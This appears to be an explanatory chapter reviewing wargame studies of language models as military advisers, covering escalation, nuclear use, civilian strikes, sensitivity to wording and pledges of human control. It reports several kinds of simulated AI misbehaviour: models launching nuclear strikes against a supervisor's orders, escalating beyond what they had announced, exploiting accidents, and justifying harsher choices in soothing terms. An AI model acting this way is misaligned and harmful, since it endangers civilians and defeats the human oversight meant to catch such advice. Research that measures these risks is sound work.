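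Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Software can compare maps and dates for every entry overnight, but it takes a trained analyst to decide whether a new fence indicates a school.

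## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot check an AI adviser's response to a crisis against a known right answer, as an analyst can check a target record against a photograph. To find out whether AI advisers favour escalation, they use wargames, invented crises in which players choose one side's moves. A language model plays a government or advises its leader. It reads a briefing and picks from a list of actions, often ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers score its choices.

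### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation design that later researchers borrowed. Eight invented nations, all played by the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27 and send any number of messages. Another model then summarised the consequences for everyone. The researchers ran the game ten times for each combination of five models and three opening scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

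Each action earned points: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's score for the day was the sum. The calm start produced these results:

| Model | Average daily score per nation | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0 |
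| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 base version | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, gave this reason for one simulated nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it."

The average escalation score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 but, unlike Llama 2, never attacked anyone. More than half of GPT-4's points came from posturing, and 15 acts of posturing add as many points as one nuclear strike.

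Rivera and colleagues did not compare their models with human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave one crisis to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated such teams. The scenario had an American carrier group facing Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second move, the players learned that a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Compared with the experts, all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

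GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". A staff that wanted a model to imitate a particular foreign leader or argue against the staff's own plan would need one more sensitive to character than these were.

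### Nuclear weapons and civilian targets

In Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, three newer models faced one another as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Counting games against itself, each model played a side 14 times:

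| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through such a replacement. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

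The rules account for some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A player who conceded therefore lost territory, while one who launched a nuclear strike lost only simulated forces. *Age of LLM* (2026) gives a clearer case of rules shaping the outcome of a two-player strategy game between models. Under its final rules, 28 of 36 matches ended in a nuclear victory and one in peace. Under earlier rules, which made conquest by ordinary forces harder, all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory.

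*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models would strike. It adapted the 2024 design to an air war among six invented nations, with 30 actions to choose from. Fifteen were air strikes, five of them on purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 67 per cent of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17 per cent. Expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use sites, which Drinkall estimated from past attacks, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

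Drinkall concedes that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. Six nations each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, or 252 in total, so random choices would have hit about 42 civilian targets per run. Llama 3.1, the worst of the three models, averaged 3.5. The models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a military staff could not accept an adviser that proposed bombing a hospital even once in a campaign.

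### The same model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in two later experiments, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons varied enormously between tests.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of an invented board game. Each model advised a country whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch ended the game in certain victory, and the instructions mentioned no civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

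*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, acting as advisers to real states, answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

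| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long contest in which escalation gains territory | Reached that level in 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless opponent, with launch certain to win | 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Written crisis with five options and no winner | Under 2% of answers |

A result such as "the model goes nuclear in most games" therefore depends at least as much on the game as on the model. Touchent's test was designed so that launching was the best move, and most models launched. An adviser that pursues whatever goal it is given is useful in most staff work, but it becomes dangerous if the staff tells it to win and leaves out the harm that winning would cause.

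The third test is the closest to a question a staff officer would ask. Its results are less alarming than those of the first two, but not reassuring. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, with the lowest rate from ERNIE, made by Baidu, and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. The test had no human comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have recommended fewer threats.

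### How changes in wording alter the advice

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control these tendencies cheaply. They reran the 2024 game from its calm start with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, ten times for each change. One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The others added fewer than 50 words each to instructions of about 1,800 words:

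| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Request to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what scholars know about escalation made little difference, but asking it to think about de-escalation before acting more than halved the escalation score. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, but their final score was about 40 per cent lower. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

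The experiment shows that instructions can reduce escalation in one small model. It did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer advice might also have been worse. Other instructions could also increase escalation, since 50 words were enough to reduce it.

Payne found such an effect with deadlines. In six games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use once and lost every match against another model. In eight games with a fixed last turn, it reached that level every time and won six. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But the change is large, and it means a model can look restrained in an open-ended test and behave very differently when it is about to lose.

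The language of a briefing can also change a model's decision. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, the figures were 40 per cent and zero. In that second version, Touchent also tried telling the model which language to reason in. With an English briefing, an instruction to reason in English, which Sonnet was presumably doing already, raised launches from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced launches in 37 per cent of runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, but allies who consulted the same model in their own languages could still receive opposite advice about the same crisis.

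The models' answers varied even when the wording of a question stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues randomly reordered the options each time they repeated a question. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other models.

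The country the model advised mattered more. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the same assumptions would affect a model playing the enemy in an American exercise, and might lead the staff to expect more aggression than the real government intends.

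### How much the experiments prove

Models in these simulations have very little information. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, a model answered a single question and could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private signal to the other side. To check whether the short list of options distorted the answers, the researchers reran some questions with "none of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 others, mostly to combine options or attach conditions to them. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed involved nuclear weapons. In 28 cases, at least one of two reviewers found that the alternative matched the model's usual answer. The list therefore left out some moderate choices but did not change the overall results much.

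Simulated moves also have no real consequences, which is a fair objection to reading the nuclear figures as forecasts. The objection has less force against comparisons with people, who face no real consequences in a wargame either. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same briefings and options as American MBA students in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The severity of the chosen actions rose for both people and models, most strongly for Gemini, Claude and Mistral. The human sample is small, with 63 decisions in the first round, and consists of students rather than generals.

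Companies replace models within months, and by late 2026 newer models had superseded every model in these experiments. Findings about particular models therefore go out of date quickly, but sensitivity to wording has persisted from GPT-3.5 in 2024 to the models of 2026. More capable models have not been reliably less prone to escalation either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning did not remove the dangerous behaviour, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Each new version should be tested with the documents, tools and instructions that a staff will use with it.

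Finally, real staffs would filter the advice, and an officer would reject a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp. Filtering works less well on advice that is plausible but slightly too aggressive, especially if reviewers are hurried and prone to automation bias. A reviewer who relied on the models' explanations could also easily miss an escalation. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as those choices became more severe.

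These experiments measure what a model recommends or does when it plays alone. None of them had people make decisions with a model's advice, and the effect of such advice on a government's decisions remains unmeasured.

### Could AI reduce misperception?

People read each other badly in crises, and language models might help. A model can read far more reports than a staff can and does not get tired or frightened. Lamparth and colleagues advise caution about AI recommendations, but they also expect that cheap simulated wargames could let states try out many more ways to deter an opponent and avoid inadvertent escalation. A human exercise takes months to organise, whereas a staff could run a model through a thousand versions of a crisis overnight and have experts examine the ones that went wrong.

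A model could also help a staff check its own reasoning. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, three of the five pieces of evidence for an attack rested at least partly on one faulty translation. Software that traced each claim to its source could have revealed this within minutes, provided it had access to the original intercepts. This task is safer to give to a model than the question of whether to strike, because people can check the answer.

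Payne's games offer mixed evidence on whether models understand opponents. The models generally forecast the other side's moves fairly well. Claude's forecasts in open-ended games were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation ladder that runs up to 1,000. In one game, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the same kind of spiral but escalated sharply to avoid looking weak.

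The models' forecasts were least accurate at the most important moments. Claude habitually and deliberately went further than it had announced, but GPT-5.2 mistook this for poor self-control. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike but still forecast a milder action, and GPT-5.2 attacked that turn. A human leader with the same evidence might have made the same mistake. These games therefore give no reason to think that an AI adviser would prevent the surprises that start wars, although it might reduce everyday misunderstandings.

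### When both sides use AI

If two governments rely on such systems, each system will be reacting partly to the other's recommendations. This resembles the coupled nuclear alerts of the Cold War, in which one side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for attack. The accidents in Payne's games reproduce this problem. When the game made a player's move more severe than intended, that player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

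Crews following a fixed checklist are more predictable than a language model that gives different answers to the same question. In 1980 American bomber crews started their engines whenever the warning display showed an attack, because their checklist required it. A Soviet officer who knew the checklist could have worked out why the engines had started. An officer watching a force that relied on such a model would have no similar guide. The checklist also stopped well short of an attack, while a model choosing among courses of action may recommend one.

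A language model's reactions may also change under pressure. In the simple model of coupled alerts, a false alarm stays small if each side reacts weakly to the other and grows large if both react strongly. Two governments that tested their systems in unhurried exercises might find only weak reactions. With a model that behaves like GPT-5.2, a deadline could then produce strong reactions that neither government had seen in testing.

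A simulated crisis can escalate even when the same model plays both sides. When Claude played itself, the game reached the nuclear steps of the ladder on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When Gemini played itself, the game reached those steps on the first turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These were single games, too few to rank the models, but they suggest that a system's safety depends partly on its opponent.

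In a real crisis, people would stand between the two systems and could telephone each other. They would break the loop if they took time to ask why the other side had moved. But if both staffs approved recommendations quickly because each expected the other to do so, having people at every step would slow the exchange very little.

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

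In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima, Peru, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its account of the talks, China called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control".

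The broader promise is therefore less well documented. It rests on one side's spoken summary, which leaves the meaning of "involved" unclear, and officials on the other side can later deny that they agreed to it. The written nuclear promise is firmer but narrower. A government could comply with its wording while using a language model to summarise the warning data, draft the options and recommend one, as long as a person made the final choice.

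Nobody can easily check either promise. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutron radiation. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement, since researchers cannot yet inspect a model and establish what it will do in a way all experts accept. They discuss confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other about their military AI without agreeing to limits. Two governments could, for example, describe which decisions their systems advise on and how a person reviews the advice. Neither could confirm the other's description, but each would have a better idea of whether a sudden move came from a leader, a commander or a recommendation approved in a hurry.
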